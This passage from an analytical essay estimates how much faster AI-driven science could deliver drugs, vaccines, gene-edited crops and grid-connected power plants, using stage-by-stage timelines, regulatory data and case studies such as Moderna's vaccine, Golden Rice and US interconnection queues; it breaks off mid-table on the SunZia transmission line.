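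Teslo replies that a drug can be likely to succeed and still need a slow trial, as in osteoporosis. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after menopause. A drug's effect in these rats predicts its effect in patients so well that 83.7% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, against 57.8% for all diseases. Yet these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

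This is good evidence that trials of reliable drugs can still be slow. It is weaker evidence about drugs that work far better than today's, because a drug can pass Phase 3 with a modest effect. The rats help researchers choose drugs that will beat the alternative, though not necessarily by much, and a small advantage takes a large trial to detect.

A *surrogate endpoint*, an early measurement that regulators accept in place of the outcome that matters to patients, can also shorten follow-up. For osteoporosis the obvious candidate is bone density, which a scan can measure long before enough patients have broken a bone. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density qualified for this purpose. The trial data was scattered among companies, nobody had much reason to pay for a measure that all their competitors could then use, and the regulatory route was long and obscure. These obstacles,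 rather than the science, held up the effort. A science-only AI might have analysed the data in an afternoon, but only after someone had persuaded the companies to share it.

Surrogates also influence which drugs companies choose to develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study in which about 92% of FDA approvals for blood cancers were based on short-term surrogates, compared with about half for solid tumours. Blood cancers also attracted 112% more private research money. Other differences between the two groups of cancers may account for some of this, but companies have a clear incentive to favour shorter trials, which leave more years of patent protection. If AI makes drug design cheap and trials stay slow, companies will probably use AI mostly for diseases where they can measure success quickly.

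Teslo also argues that AI models will need much more data from small human trials before they can predict results with near-certainty, because they learn mainly from cells and animals, which are imperfect guides to people. These trials could start sooner. In Australia, an ethics committee can approve most early trials and the regulator only has to be notified. People in the industry told Teslo informally that dosing there begins in about half the time it takes in the United States.

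The best reply to the essay was a reader's comment on the site of its publisher, Asimov Press. The commenter objected that Teslo was judging a very capable AI by today's methods, when such a system might invent simulations or lab-grown organs that predict human results with 99% certainty. The commenter added that if every patient in a trial for a chronic disease were healthy after a few months, nobody would insist on 15 years of follow-up. Teslo concedes in a footnote that trials can stop early when the benefit is overwhelming, but doesn't think this solves the general problem.

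The fastest recent approvals partly support the commenter. Amgen's lung cancer drug Lumakras took about 2.8 years from the start of Phase 1 to approval. According to Smith and colleagues, Amgen chose patients whose tumours had a particular mutation and ran Phase 1 straight into a larger trial. Tumours shrank in about 36% of patients, and the FDA accepted this as a surrogate for longer or better lives. In return, Amgen had to run further trials after approval. The FDA's review took about five months.

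Lumakras is a rare exception, though. The fastest tenth of cancer drugs took up to 4.9 years, and seven of the eight fast cases that Smith and colleagues profile are drugs for rare diseases. AI-designed drugs have not yet shown the larger effects that would make such speed common. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports results from a small sample of AI-enabled drugs from small companies. Their success rate in Phase 1 was 75%, well above the rate for similar companies' other drugs, but they did no better than those drugs in Phase 2, which begins to test efficacy.

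The commenter's argument is most convincing for a disease that a drug can visibly cure, and much less so for prevention. A healthy 60-year-old on a drug that will prevent dementia looks the same as a healthy 60-year-old on a placebo, and a better drug doesn't change that. Without a trustworthy surrogate endpoint, the trial has to run until people in the placebo group fall ill.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, by Epstein and Niazi, sensibly proposes that regulators decide between these cases by stating which uncertainty each trial is meant to resolve and dropping the trial if other evidence resolves it. For a biosimilar, a near copy of an existing biological drug, laboratory comparison with the original can sometimes make another efficacy trial unnecessary. For an Alzheimer's drug whose mechanism nobody has tried in people, Epstein and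 Niazi see no substitute for a real trial.

### The Covid-19 vaccine

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows how fast the whole process can go. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and two days later Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled the vaccine's design. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, phase 3 began on 27 July, and the FDA authorised emergency use on 18 December, 342 days after the sequence came out. Design took about two of those days, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have brought authorisation forward by about two days.

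Designing the vaccine in two days was possible only because of years of earlier research. Scientists who worked on the related diseases SARS and MERS had identified the spike protein on the surface of coronaviruses as a good target and found two small changes that hold it in the right shape. Others had learned how to modify messenger RNA, which carries the instructions for making the protein, so that it provokes less of an immune reaction, and how to deliver it into cells using tiny particles of fat. A timeline that starts in January 2020 leaves out nearly all of this work. Faster science could have saved much more time in that earlier research than in the two days of design.

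After that, Moderna overlapped steps that companies usually take one after another. Phase 2 started at the end of May and Phase 3 two months later, while researchers were still monitoring volunteers from the earlier trials. The company also began large-scale production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. The US government paid for much of this, so a failure would have wasted public money but no time. Doses were ready to ship when the authorisation came.

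The high infection rate during the pandemic made the trial faster. Phase 3 had about 30,000 participants, and the plan called for 151 cases of Covid-19 before the final analysis. By late November there were 196, of which 185 were in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine had prevented about 94% of cases. At a tenth of the infection rate, the trial would have had about 20 cases by then, and the researchers would have had to wait much longer or recruit many more people to reach 151. Some of the wait didn't depend on the number of cases, because the FDA wanted at least two months of safety data on half the participants after their last dose.

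Emergency authorisation also has a lower standard than full approval, which the vaccine received on 31 January 2022. Measured to full approval, it took just over two years, about a fifth of the time the average drug takes. Companies with enough money could copy the overlapping phases and early production, but they can't count on the disease spreading widely during the trial, and few other drugs have such a large effect on an outcome that appears within weeks.

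### Faster review and slower uptake

The FDA has tried to shorten its own part of the process. In June 2025 it announced a national priority voucher, which is meant to cut the time to a decision from the usual ten to twelve months to one or two. Companies with a voucher have to submit their manufacturing data and a draft label at least 60 days before the final application, so part of the work is moved to before the review period begins.

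The health department's average of 16.2 months for review includes the time companies spend answering questions and amending their applications. The average ranges from 9.6 months for cancer drugs to 31.7 for pain and anaesthesia drugs. Cutting review to two months would save about 14 of the 117 months, or 12%, but only for the few drugs that receive a voucher. A science-only AI could also help companies without a voucher by finding gaps in their applications before the FDA does.

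In February 2026 the agency's leaders said that the default requirement would become one pivotal trial, the kind that provides the main evidence for approval, instead of two. Companies ran an average of 2.66 Phase 3 trials per application in the health department's data. When they run these trials at the same time, dropping one lowers the cost and the number of patients needed but saves little time. It would save more time in a rare disease, where both trials have to recruit from the same small group of patients.

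Even with all these changes, the FDA could still have a queue if AI multiplies the number of good candidates. Roland notes that the FDA is modernising its use of AI and has issued draft guidance on how companies may use AI in their submissions.

After a drug is approved, insurers still have to decide whether to pay for it. The private plans that provide drug coverage under Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, have up to 180 days to decide on a new drug, and they may still require patients to try a cheaper one first. Some drugs are also sold in only one country for a long time. Of the 79 new active substances launched in 2025, 30 went on sale only in China, according to the IQVIA Institute.

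Doctors can take much longer than insurers. A large American trial showed in 1981 that beta-blockers, which slow the heart, reduce deaths after a heart attack. In 1996 American health plans reported that only about 62% of eligible patients were getting them, and the figure passed 90% only in the following decade. Doctors already knew these drugs, so neither invention nor approval explains the delay. Closing the gap took measurement, reminders and changes in hospital routine, and a better drug would not have helped much.

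In the interview with Patel, Amodei said it took a year and a half to get Covid-19 vaccines "out to everyone". That is quick for a new medicine, even if "everyone" is an overstatement. His example of a slow rollout is the polio vaccine, which has existed for more than 50 years and still doesn't reach every child in the most remote places.

Design can make some of this easier. A pill is simpler to deliver than an infusion, and a vaccine that survives at room temperature can reach villages that have no freezer. In the podcast by Dattani and Trefethen, Trefethen is especially hopeful about new uses for existing small-molecule drugs, the simple chemical compounds in most pills, because manufacturers already know how to make them cheaply. Antibodies and gene therapies are harder to make and deliver, so they may reach fewer people even if they work better.

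Scale-up usually adds little to the total development time, because companies prepare production during the trials. This takes deliberate effort for newer kinds of treatment. Smith and colleagues credit early investment in manufacturing with keeping scale-up from lengthening the development of several of the fast cell and gene therapies.

The table below uses the health department's averages and assumes five years for uptake, which is between the uptake times of the Covid-19 vaccine and beta-blockers. The shares are rounded.

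| Stage | Years | Share of the time to approval | Share including uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and animal tests | 2.6 | 27% | 18% |
| Physical testing in people | 5.8 | 60% | 39% |
| Approval | 1.4 | 14% | 9% |
| Scale-up | Runs alongside the trials | – | – |
| Uptake | 5 | – | 34% |
| Total | 9.8 to approval, 14.8 with uptake | 100% | 100% |

If uptake took 25 years, about as long as it did for beta-blockers, design and animal tests would make up only 7 or 8% of the total time.

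## A new crop trait

A typical genetically modified (GM) crop trait takes longer to reach the market than a typical medicine, even though it doesn't require trials in patients or five years of follow-up. Plants have to be grown one generation at a time, and a trait sold worldwide has to satisfy regulators in the countries that buy the harvest as well as in those that grow it.

### From a gene to a planted field

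Suppose a seed company wants maize that resists rootworm, a beetle larva that eats the roots. Researchers look, often in soil bacteria, for a gene whose protein kills the larva. They join the gene to DNA that switches it on in the roots. They insert this *construct* into maize cells using either a microbe that naturally transfers DNA to plants or a gun that fires metal particles coated with the construct. Then they grow whole plants from the altered cells.

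The construct usually inserts into a different part of the genome each time, and breeders call each insertion an *event*. Some events make too little of the protein, and others break a useful gene, so the company compares many of them in greenhouses and fields before choosing one. Regulators approve the event, not just the gene, so a company that later switches to another event has to repeat much of the safety work.

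The chosen event is often in a variety that is easy to work with in the laboratory but yields poorly. Breeders therefore cross it into commercial varieties, a step called *introgression*, and test the results across a wide area. Other staff study the composition of the grain and the protein's effects on animals and harmless insects. According to *Enabling Genome Editing for Enhanced Agricultural Sustainability*, growing the crop requires an environmental risk assessment, and exporting it requires food and feed approvals from trading partners. Finally, the company multiplies the seed and farmers plant it.

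### The industry's own figures

In 2022 the consultancy AgbioInvestor surveyed four large developers, BASF, Bayer, Corteva and Syngenta, for CropLife International, the trade association that represents them. The survey covered major commodity crop traits approved for growing in two countries and for import in at least five. A trait took 16.5 years on average, according to AgroPages' *How long and how much?* (2022). The headline cost is $116 million, but the stage costs reproduced in *Genome Editing, R&D, and Heterogeneous Regulatory Regimes* (Beghin, This and Jones, 2024) add up to $115 million.

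| Work | Months | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Early discovery | 25.5 | 2.8 |
| Late discovery | 27.7 | 4.8 |
| Improving the construct | 28.6 | 13.4 |
| Producing and choosing the event | 35.3 | 21.8 |
| Introgression and wide-area testing | 78.6 | 29.0 |
| Regulatory studies | 112.2 | 32.9 |
| Registration | 92.4 | 10.3 |

AgroPages reports that regulation accounted for 37.6% of the cost and 51.1% of the time. The 51.1% is a share of the total months in the table, which overlap and add up to about 33 years, rather than of the 16.5 years to launch.

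The averages can't show what sets the launch date. The five technical stages add up to 16.3 years and the two regulatory stages to 17.1, so either set could fill the whole period. The change over time is more informative. A 2011 survey of six developers, summarised in ISAAA's *Getting a Biotech Crop to Market* (2011), found an average of 13.1 years and $136 million. Ontario Grain Farmer's *Putting a price on plant biotechnology* puts the regulatory part of that cost at $35.1 million. Non-regulatory costs therefore fell from about $101 million to $72 million, before adjusting for inflation, while the average time to launch grew by 3.4 years. AgroPages reports that regulatory time rose by almost 140%. Regulation probably sets the launch date for many of these traits, although the companies that supplied the figures want lighter rules.

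Developers in the 2011 survey screened an average of 6,204 genes, constructs and events for each trait they sold, mostly during discovery. An AI model that predicted which ones would fail could save a lot of greenhouse space.

Smaller projects can be much cheaper. *Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants* cites a plan by two non-profit institutions to develop a potato resistant to late blight for a single developing country. The project was estimated to cost $1.3 to $1.5 million but would still take eight to nine years.

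### Seasons, crosses and the slowest country

Each cross back to the commercial variety halves the remaining share of the laboratory variety's genome. After a first cross and n further ones, that share averages

(1/2)ⁿ⁺¹

Six further crosses bring it down to 1/128, or 0.8%. With one more generation to make the plants breed true, the work takes eight generations. This takes eight years outdoors in Iowa, but under three years with greenhouses and winter fields that allow three generations a year. Breeders can also read each seedling's DNA and keep the plants with the least unwanted material, which may reduce the six crosses to about three. Better planning reduces the number of generations, but each one still takes about four months.

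This floor is much shorter than the 6.6 years that companies report for introgression and wide-area testing. The companies breed the trait into many varieties and have to see how those varieties yield in wet and dry years.

Multiplying the seed also takes time. If a company starts with 20 kilograms of soybeans and harvests fifty times what it plants each season, it has 2,500 tonnes after three seasons and 125,000 after four. Planting a million hectares at 60 kilograms a hectare takes 60,000 tonnes, so the company needs four seasons. It can grow two crops a year by using both hemispheres, and can do this while it waits for approvals.

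Those approvals can delay a launch everywhere, because grain from different farms mixes in the same trucks and ships. Syngenta began selling its Viptera maize in the United States in 2011, before China had approved imports. China started rejecting American shipments in late 2013, and Syngenta later agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle claims from farmers and grain businesses. Other developers have waited for import approval. American authorities cleared Enlist E3 soybeans in 2014, but the full launch came only in 2019, after China approved imports.

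China has traditionally required approval in the exporting country before starting its own review, so the two waits add up. Where countries review a trait at the same time, the wait lasts as long as the slowest review. Suppose each of five importers has an 80% chance of deciding within three years, independently of the others. The chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or 33%. A science-only AI could prepare five excellent applications, but the company might still have to wait for one regulator. Countries could shorten the wait by accepting each other's evidence, and *Introduction and scientific justification of data transportability for confined field testing* argues for using field-trial data across borders.

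### When no foreign DNA remains

A gene-edited crop can skip part of this. Suppose researchers want wheat that resists mildew and know of a wheat gene that the fungus depends on. They use CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA, to cut the gene in wheat cells, and the cells disable it by repairing the cut imperfectly. If the DNA encoding CRISPR has entered a plant's genome at one place, and both copies of the target gene have already been edited, about a quarter of the plant's self-pollinated offspring inherit the edit without the CRISPR DNA. The researchers keep these plants.

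If a gene-edited plant contains no foreign gene, countries that treat it like a conventional plant don't require most of the special safety studies and GM import approvals. Introgression may also take less time if researchers can edit a commercial variety directly. They still have to find the right gene, grow the plants, test them in the field and multiply the seed.

Beghin and colleagues compared the time to market for edited crops under both kinds of regulation.

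| Crop and source of the estimate | Regulated as GM | Regulated as conventional | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly field crops, expert survey | 11 years | 5 years | 55% |
| Field crops, AgbioInvestor data plus assumptions | 15 years | 10 years | 33% |
| New grapevine variety, France | 23 years | 19 years | 17% |

The ten years in the second row are a scenario rather than a measurement, because Beghin and colleagues assumed that editing halves the time for introgression and testing and cuts each regulatory stage to a year. The grapevine estimate is the most useful for finding the minimum time. Lighter rules remove a four-year European GM approval, but 12 years of field trials remain because vines mature slowly.

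### The rules in late 2026

The EU has adopted lighter rules for some gene-edited plants, but they don't apply yet. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes Regulation 2026/1388, adopted on 17 June 2026, which divides plants made with new genomic techniques into two categories. Category 1 plants, which meet criteria of equivalence to conventional plants, follow a simplified route, while category 2 plants stay under an adapted version of the GM rules. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticidal substances can't enter category 1, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). The regulation applies two years after it enters into force, so edited plants remain under the GM rules until at least mid-2028. An edited soybean that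 American regulators exempt today may therefore still have to wait for European approval.

England's lighter regime comes from the Precision Breeding Act of 2023, whose detailed rules for plants took effect in November 2025. It covers plants whose genetic changes could have arisen through traditional breeding or natural processes. Developers notify the government before a field trial. Before selling the plant, they need confirmation that it qualifies and a separate authorisation for its use in food or animal feed. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have not adopted this system.

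On 2 December 2024, a US court struck down the Department of Agriculture's 2020 regulations on engineered organisms, and the older ones took effect again. According to USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), the department regulates an engineered organism if a plant pest supplied, received or carried the DNA, or if officials have reason to believe the organism is a plant pest. The developer can then petition for release by showing that the organism poses no plant pest risk.

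Breakthrough Institute's *Some Biotechnology Product Reviews Have Gotten Faster, Despite Changing Regulations* counts 30 petition reviews completed between 2015 and 2025. None met the deadline, and 22 took at least twice the time allowed. Edited plants often don't need a petition. Morrison Foerster's *APHIS Reinstates Legacy Biotechnology Regulations* describes edited maize that the department declined to regulate because no DNA from the editing process remained. Developers can ask the department to confirm in writing that it won't regulate a plant, and the Breakthrough Institute found that the department has more than halved its response time since the ruling.

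The department planned to propose new exemptions in July 2026, but Bergeson and Hutton reported on 3 August that it had not yet published the proposal (*USDA's 2026 Unified Agenda Includes Biobased Product and Biotechnology Rulemakings*, 2026). Petitions were still in use on 9 November, when the department announced one for a GM maize (Bergeson, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*, 2026).

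### Golden Rice

Golden Rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Ordinary white rice provides no vitamin A, and a lack of it can blind or kill young children. The group led by Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer published the first version in January 2000. In July 2021, the Philippines approved a later version for growing.

| Period | Years | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 5 | The first rice had only 1.6 micrograms of carotenoids per gram; Syngenta scientists raised this to as much as 37 |
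| 2005–2014 | 9 | Breeders crossed the trait into Asian varieties and ran field trials, but the leading event yielded poorly |
| 2014–2017 | 3 | Developers switched to another event and prepared its safety evidence |
| 2017–2021 | 4.5 | Philippine regulators reviewed it, approving it as food in December 2019 and for growing in July 2021 |

Supporters blame regulation and opposition for most of the delay. Potrykus wrote in *Nature* in 2010 that the rice had been ready in the laboratory by 1999, that it would probably reach the market in 2012, and that special rules for genetic engineering explained the gap. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay. They counted the rice as available from 2000, when it contained very little beta-carotene and nobody had bred it into the varieties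 farmers wanted.

The critics' account fits those early years better. In 2016 the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued that the rice still wasn't ready and that activists had not been the main obstacle. Protesters destroyed a Philippine trial plot in August 2013, but trials continued elsewhere, and the poor yields would have stopped the launch anyway. Indian researchers later found that, in this version of the rice, the inserted DNA had disrupted a gene involved in moving a growth hormone around the plant. An AI that predicted this from the insertion site could have saved several years.

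Regulation still contributed to the technical delays. Because regulators approve individual events, developers had strong reasons to settle on one early, and restrictions on outdoor trials made its weakness harder to discover. Better prediction and easier trials would both have helped.

The courts played a larger role later. In December 2015 the Philippine Supreme Court, ruling on a GM eggplant, struck down the country's rules for GM crops. It reversed itself in July 2016, but the government had already written new rules by then. Farmers began planting Golden Rice in 2022, after its approval in 2021. In April 2024, in a case brought by the farmers' network MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others, the Court of Appeals revoked the permit, citing scientific uncertainty about safety and inadequate monitoring. Regulators in Australia, Canada and the United States had earlier raised no objection to the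 rice's safety as food.

Opponents also argue that supplements and varied diets are better answers to malnutrition, and that beta-carotene breaks down in storage. These objections raise reasonable questions about how much the rice would help, but they don't show that eating it is dangerous. It is harder to establish whether the rice is being grown, because ISAAA's *High-Zinc Rice Achieves High Yield in Ilocos Norte Pilot in the Philippines* (2026) reports a pilot harvest but calls the crop high-zinc rice in the headline and Golden Rice in the summary.

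Golden Rice would need more than legal permission for people to eat it. A study described in ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) linked Filipino consumers' acceptance to communication and to how easily they thought they could buy the rice. An AI that only did science could raise the yield or make the vitamin last longer, but it couldn't run the public campaign.

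### Years and shares by stage

Farmers can adopt a profitable trait quickly because it comes in seed they can plant with their existing machinery. Herbicide-tolerant soybeans went on sale in the United States in 1996 and covered more than half of the country's soybean area by 2000. By contrast, farmers in the European Union grow only one GM trait, in maize in Spain and Portugal, according to *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies* (Brookes and Smyth, 2024).

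The table uses four years for the uptake of a GM trait. It assumes that work on the construct begins when discovery ends, and that registration continues until launch. The figures in the gene-edited column come from the expert survey and assume that the crop is regulated as a conventional one.

| Stage | GM trait, years | Share to launch | Share including uptake | Gene-edited crop, years | Share to launch |
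|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 6.8 | 41% | 33% | 1.5 | 30% |
| Physical testing before registration | 2.0 | 12% | 10% | 1.5 | 30% |
| Approval (for the GM trait, alongside breeding and more testing) | 7.7 | 47% | 38% | 1 | 20% |
| Scale-up and launch | Alongside approval | – | – | 1 | 20% |
| Uptake | 4 | – | 20% | No good estimate | – |
| Total to launch | 16.5 | 100% | – | 5 | 100% |

The two totals come from different surveys, so the gap between them overstates how much time editing saves. The experts who estimated five years for an edited crop estimated only 11 for the same crop under GM rules. If design took no time, the GM trait would still take at least 9.7 years to reach the market. The real saving would be less than 6.8 years, because part of that time is spent growing plants to find out whether a gene works.

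## A power plant and its grid connection

A solar farm in the United States requires almost no invention. The developer buys panels, inverters and transformers from catalogues. The panel went through design, testing and scale-up long ago, so each new farm is part of its uptake. Even so, the typical American power plant that opened in 2025 had applied to join the grid more than five years earlier, and a better panel would have saved very little of that time.

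### From a lease to a live connection

Suppose a developer wants to build a 200-megawatt solar farm. It looks for flat land near a transmission line and signs leases with the owners, which gives it *site control*. It then applies to the grid operator, which studies how the farm would affect the network. The studies lead to an *interconnection agreement*, a contract that sets the technical terms and the developer's share of the costs.

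The developer also needs land-use and environmental permits, a buyer for the electricity, and a loan. It has to order a large transformer to raise the farm's voltage to that of the transmission line. Construction crews then drive in the posts, mount the panels and lay the cables. Finally, engineers test the safety equipment and energise the farm, which means connecting it to the live grid.

### What a grid study calculates

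The grid operator starts with a computer model of the network as expected in the year the farm is due to open. The model includes existing lines and power plants, forecast demand, and other proposed plants that are ahead in the queue or in the same study group. Engineers add the farm's 200 megawatts and calculate the flow on every line. Electricity spreads over all available paths, so a new farm can overload a line many miles away.

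They then remove one line or transformer at a time and repeat the calculation, because the grid has to keep working if any single part fails. Suppose power leaves the area over two identical lines, each able to carry 700 megawatts, and existing plants already send 250 megawatts. With both lines working, they could carry another 1,150 megawatts. But if one fails, the other has to carry everything, so the usable spare capacity is only 700 − 250 = 450 megawatts.

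Other calculations check whether circuit breakers could interrupt the larger short-circuit current, and whether voltages would recover in the seconds after a fault. The last study specifies any new equipment needed, what it would cost and how long it would take to build.

The developer usually pays for these upgrades, at least at first. PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues* gives average connection costs of $243 per kilowatt for solar and $218 for onshore wind. At the solar price, connecting the 200-megawatt farm would cost about $49 million.

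A withdrawal can change the results for everyone else. Suppose four such farms apply together. Their 800 megawatts exceed the spare 450, so the area needs a third line, which costs $90 million, or $22.5 million per farm. If one developer drops out, the other three farms still need the line, and their shares rise to $30 million each. A second developer finds this too expensive and also leaves. The last two farms produce only 400 megawatts, which the existing lines can carry, so they don't need the new line. The grid operator has had to redo the study twice.

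When operators studied applications one at a time, the first farm to exceed the limit could face the whole $90 million bill. If a farm ahead of it withdrew, the bill could pass to the next farm in the queue, and the operator had to restudy the projects behind the one that withdrew.

### Five years in the queue

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory collects data on applications to connect power plants to the grid. Rand, Manderlink and colleagues (2025) found in *Queued Up* that the median time from application to commercial operation was under two years for plants built in 2000–2007 and over four years for those built in 2018–2024. The yearly medians increased steadily.

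| Plants completed in | Application to operation | Agreement to operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 or 2008 | 22 months (2008) | 11 months (2007) |
| 2015 | 36 months | 19 months |
| 2024 | 55 months | 35 months |

The laboratory's 2026 edition, which the American Public Power Association summarised in July, puts the median for 2025 at more than five years. Projects that signed an agreement in 2025 had waited well over three years for it.

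These last two figures describe different projects, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the time between agreement and operation. Plants completed in 2024 seem to have spent more time after the agreement than before it. If the projects that signed in 2025 also need 35 months after signing, they will open about six years or more after they applied.

The data on times from application to operation also leave out New England and MISO, the main grid operator in the Midwest. Rand and colleagues have applications from grid operators that cover about 97% of American generating capacity, but they have these times for only 72% of completed projects. Those projects are in California, Texas, New York, the central plains, parts of the Southeast and West, and the area served by PJM, an operator that covers all or part of 13 states from the Atlantic coast to Illinois. More than half of the plants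 in the 2024 figure are in Texas, where connections are faster, so the typical wait elsewhere was probably longer than 55 months.

Most proposed plants never open. Of the capacity for which developers requested a grid connection in 2000–2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and 75% had been withdrawn. These figures understate developers' success, because some apply at several sites and keep only the one with the cheapest connection. But many projects also withdraw after signing a connection agreement. Of the agreements signed in 2000–2021, 36% had ended in withdrawal by the end of 2024. If each of the four farms in the example had a 36% chance of withdrawing after signing, independently of the others, the chance that all four stayed would be only 17%.

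### Waiting for a transformer

Average waits for transformers rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. In the consultancy's survey for the second quarter of 2025, reported by POWER Magazine, the wait was 144 weeks for generator step-up transformers, the kind a solar farm needs, and 128 weeks for power transformers. By May 2026, the wait for high-capacity units was up to four years, according to pv magazine (2026). Demand for step-up transformers rose 274% between 2019 and 2025.

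A developer that ordered its transformer on the day it applied for a grid connection would have it in under three years, probably before the connection agreement was ready. The transformer would then not delay the project. But most applications fail, and few developers want to pay for a transformer they may never use. If they wait for the agreement before ordering, the 144-week delivery time is added to their time in the queue. Large developers can partly avoid this delay by ordering several transformers and sending them to whichever farms get permission first.

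Uncertainty about the grid connection therefore lengthens the time projects spend in the queue and also discourages developers from doing other work in parallel, which delays projects further. Drug companies have a similar problem when they decide whether to prepare for Phase 3 trials before the Phase 2 results arrive.

A developer who turns to gas has to wait for a turbine. In July 2026 GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, and its main competitors were also booking four to five years ahead, according to Utility Dive. GE Vernova expected to have 125 gigawatts of orders and reservations by the end of the year, more than six years of output at its current capacity of 20 gigawatts a year. It plans to reach 30 gigawatts a year by 2030. S&P Global reported that Siemens Energy had no open slots until its 2028 financial year, and that those for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly.

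These are mature products, so the shortage has little to do with invention. Better engineering, such as a transformer design that uses less of a scarce material, might still help, but someone would have to test the design and retool a factory to make it.

### Why Texas is faster

Most of Texas has its own grid, run by an operator called ERCOT and largely outside federal regulation. Since 2010, projects on this grid have taken an average of 23.3 months from application to agreement. That is about a third less time than projects elsewhere that asked for the usual kind of connection, which took about 36 months.

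Its operator lets new plants connect before the wider network is upgraded, but tells them to reduce their output when the lines are full. This approach is called "connect and manage". In the example above, all four farms could connect without the third line. When the existing plants were sending 250 megawatts, the new farms could together send only 450 of their 800 megawatts. Developers get a connection sooner but risk having electricity they can't sell.

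Developers in other regions can also ask for a connection that doesn't guarantee delivery when the grid is congested. Rand and colleagues found that getting one took about 35 months on average, which isn't significantly less than 36. So a weaker guarantee alone doesn't explain the speed in Texas, and the way the operator there handles applications seems to matter too.

The effect of plant size also suggests that rules cause part of the delay. The median wait for an agreement is 18 months for plants of 5 to 20 megawatts and about 30 months for larger ones. Federal rules switch at 20 megawatts from the procedure for small generators to the one for large generators. If larger plants waited longer mainly because they affect the grid more, the wait should keep rising with size above 20 megawatts, but it hardly changes.

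Developers also complete a larger share of the capacity they propose in Texas. By the end of 2024, 22% of the capacity they had applied to connect there in 2000–2019 was running, compared with 9% in California and 8% in New York. Connection rules can't be the only reason, because Texas also has plenty of private land and strong demand for new plants.

### What the reforms have changed

In July 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees most of the country's transmission, issued Order 2023. Grid operators now have to study projects in groups and face penalties for delays. Developers have to pay larger deposits and control 90% of their site before they apply. This is meant to discourage speculative applications, so that fewer withdrawals disrupt the studies.

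The queue shrank from a peak of nearly 2,600 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 2,061 two years later. California's queue fell from 363 to 182 gigawatts between 2023 and 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Not all of the decline is due to the reforms. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* attributes part of the surge in withdrawals in late 2025 to changes in tax law.

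Waiting times have started to fall as well. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that plants opening in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years for those that opened in 2025. The typical plant in the 2026 group applied in about 2021, before Order 2023 existed, so the new study process can't explain much of the improvement, though a different mix of plants might.

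The withdrawal figures are better evidence. Projects that withdrew in 2024 had spent a median of 40 months in the queue. The median fell to 21 months for those that withdrew in the first half of 2026, many of which had applied after the reforms began. If weak projects leave before the later studies, the remaining ones should need fewer restudies. The grid operators for California, Texas, the Midwest and the central plains also signed agreements for a record amount of capacity in 2025.

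PJM's future statistics may understate how long developers wait for a grid connection. PJM stopped reviewing new applications in 2022 and made projects left over from its old queue reapply by April 2026 as new ones. A developer who first applied in 2022 may therefore be recorded as a 2026 applicant, which would leave out four years of waiting. PJM expects to issue agreements within one to two years under the new system, but the first group has only just started.

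Many projects are delayed after they sign a grid connection agreement. PJM, a grid operator, counted about 46 gigawatts of projects with signed agreements in *Generation Interconnection* (2025), many of them held up by permits, siting and supply chains. PJM has an interest in blaming others for the delays, but California had the same problem. Solar plants built there since 2018 typically took more than four years to open after signing, which Rand and colleagues attribute largely to delays with power contracts, permits and transmission lines.

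The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Interconnection Challenge* cites research showing that two-thirds of American consumers were already in regions with policies like those in Order 2023, and that these regions still had some of the longest queues.

### Environmental reviews and the SunZia line

A solar farm on private land may need only state and county permits. If it needs a federal decision, for example because it crosses federal land, an agency usually has to review its environmental effects first. The most thorough review is an *environmental impact statement*. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median of 2.2 years for those completed in 2024, down from 3.6 years in 2019. About 41% of them took two years or less, which has been the legal deadline since 2023. The figures cover all kinds of federal decisions,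 from infrastructure to land management plans, and include any pauses in the work.

About 99% of federal environmental reviews are shorter than this. The Department of Transportation's environmental assessments, a simpler kind of review, took 9.6 months on average in 2021–2023. However, of the 1,903 impact statements completed in 2010–2024, 15 took between 13 and 14 years. In January 2026 the council finalized the repeal of its own review regulations (*Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, 2026), which left the underlying law and its deadline in place.

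Long transmission lines are especially slow to develop because they cross many owners' land. SunZia is a 550-mile line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona. It was first planned in 2006, according to Inside Climate News' *SunZia Southwest Transmission Project Receives Final Federal Approval*, and federal permitting began in 2009. The dates below come mainly from the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *U.S. Senator Martin Heinrich’s Work to Deliver on the Promise* and SunZia Transmission's *SunZia Southwest Transmission Project Annual Progress Report* (2026).

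| Period | Years | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 – January 2015 | About 6 | First federal review, which ended in approval after a dispute over a missile range |
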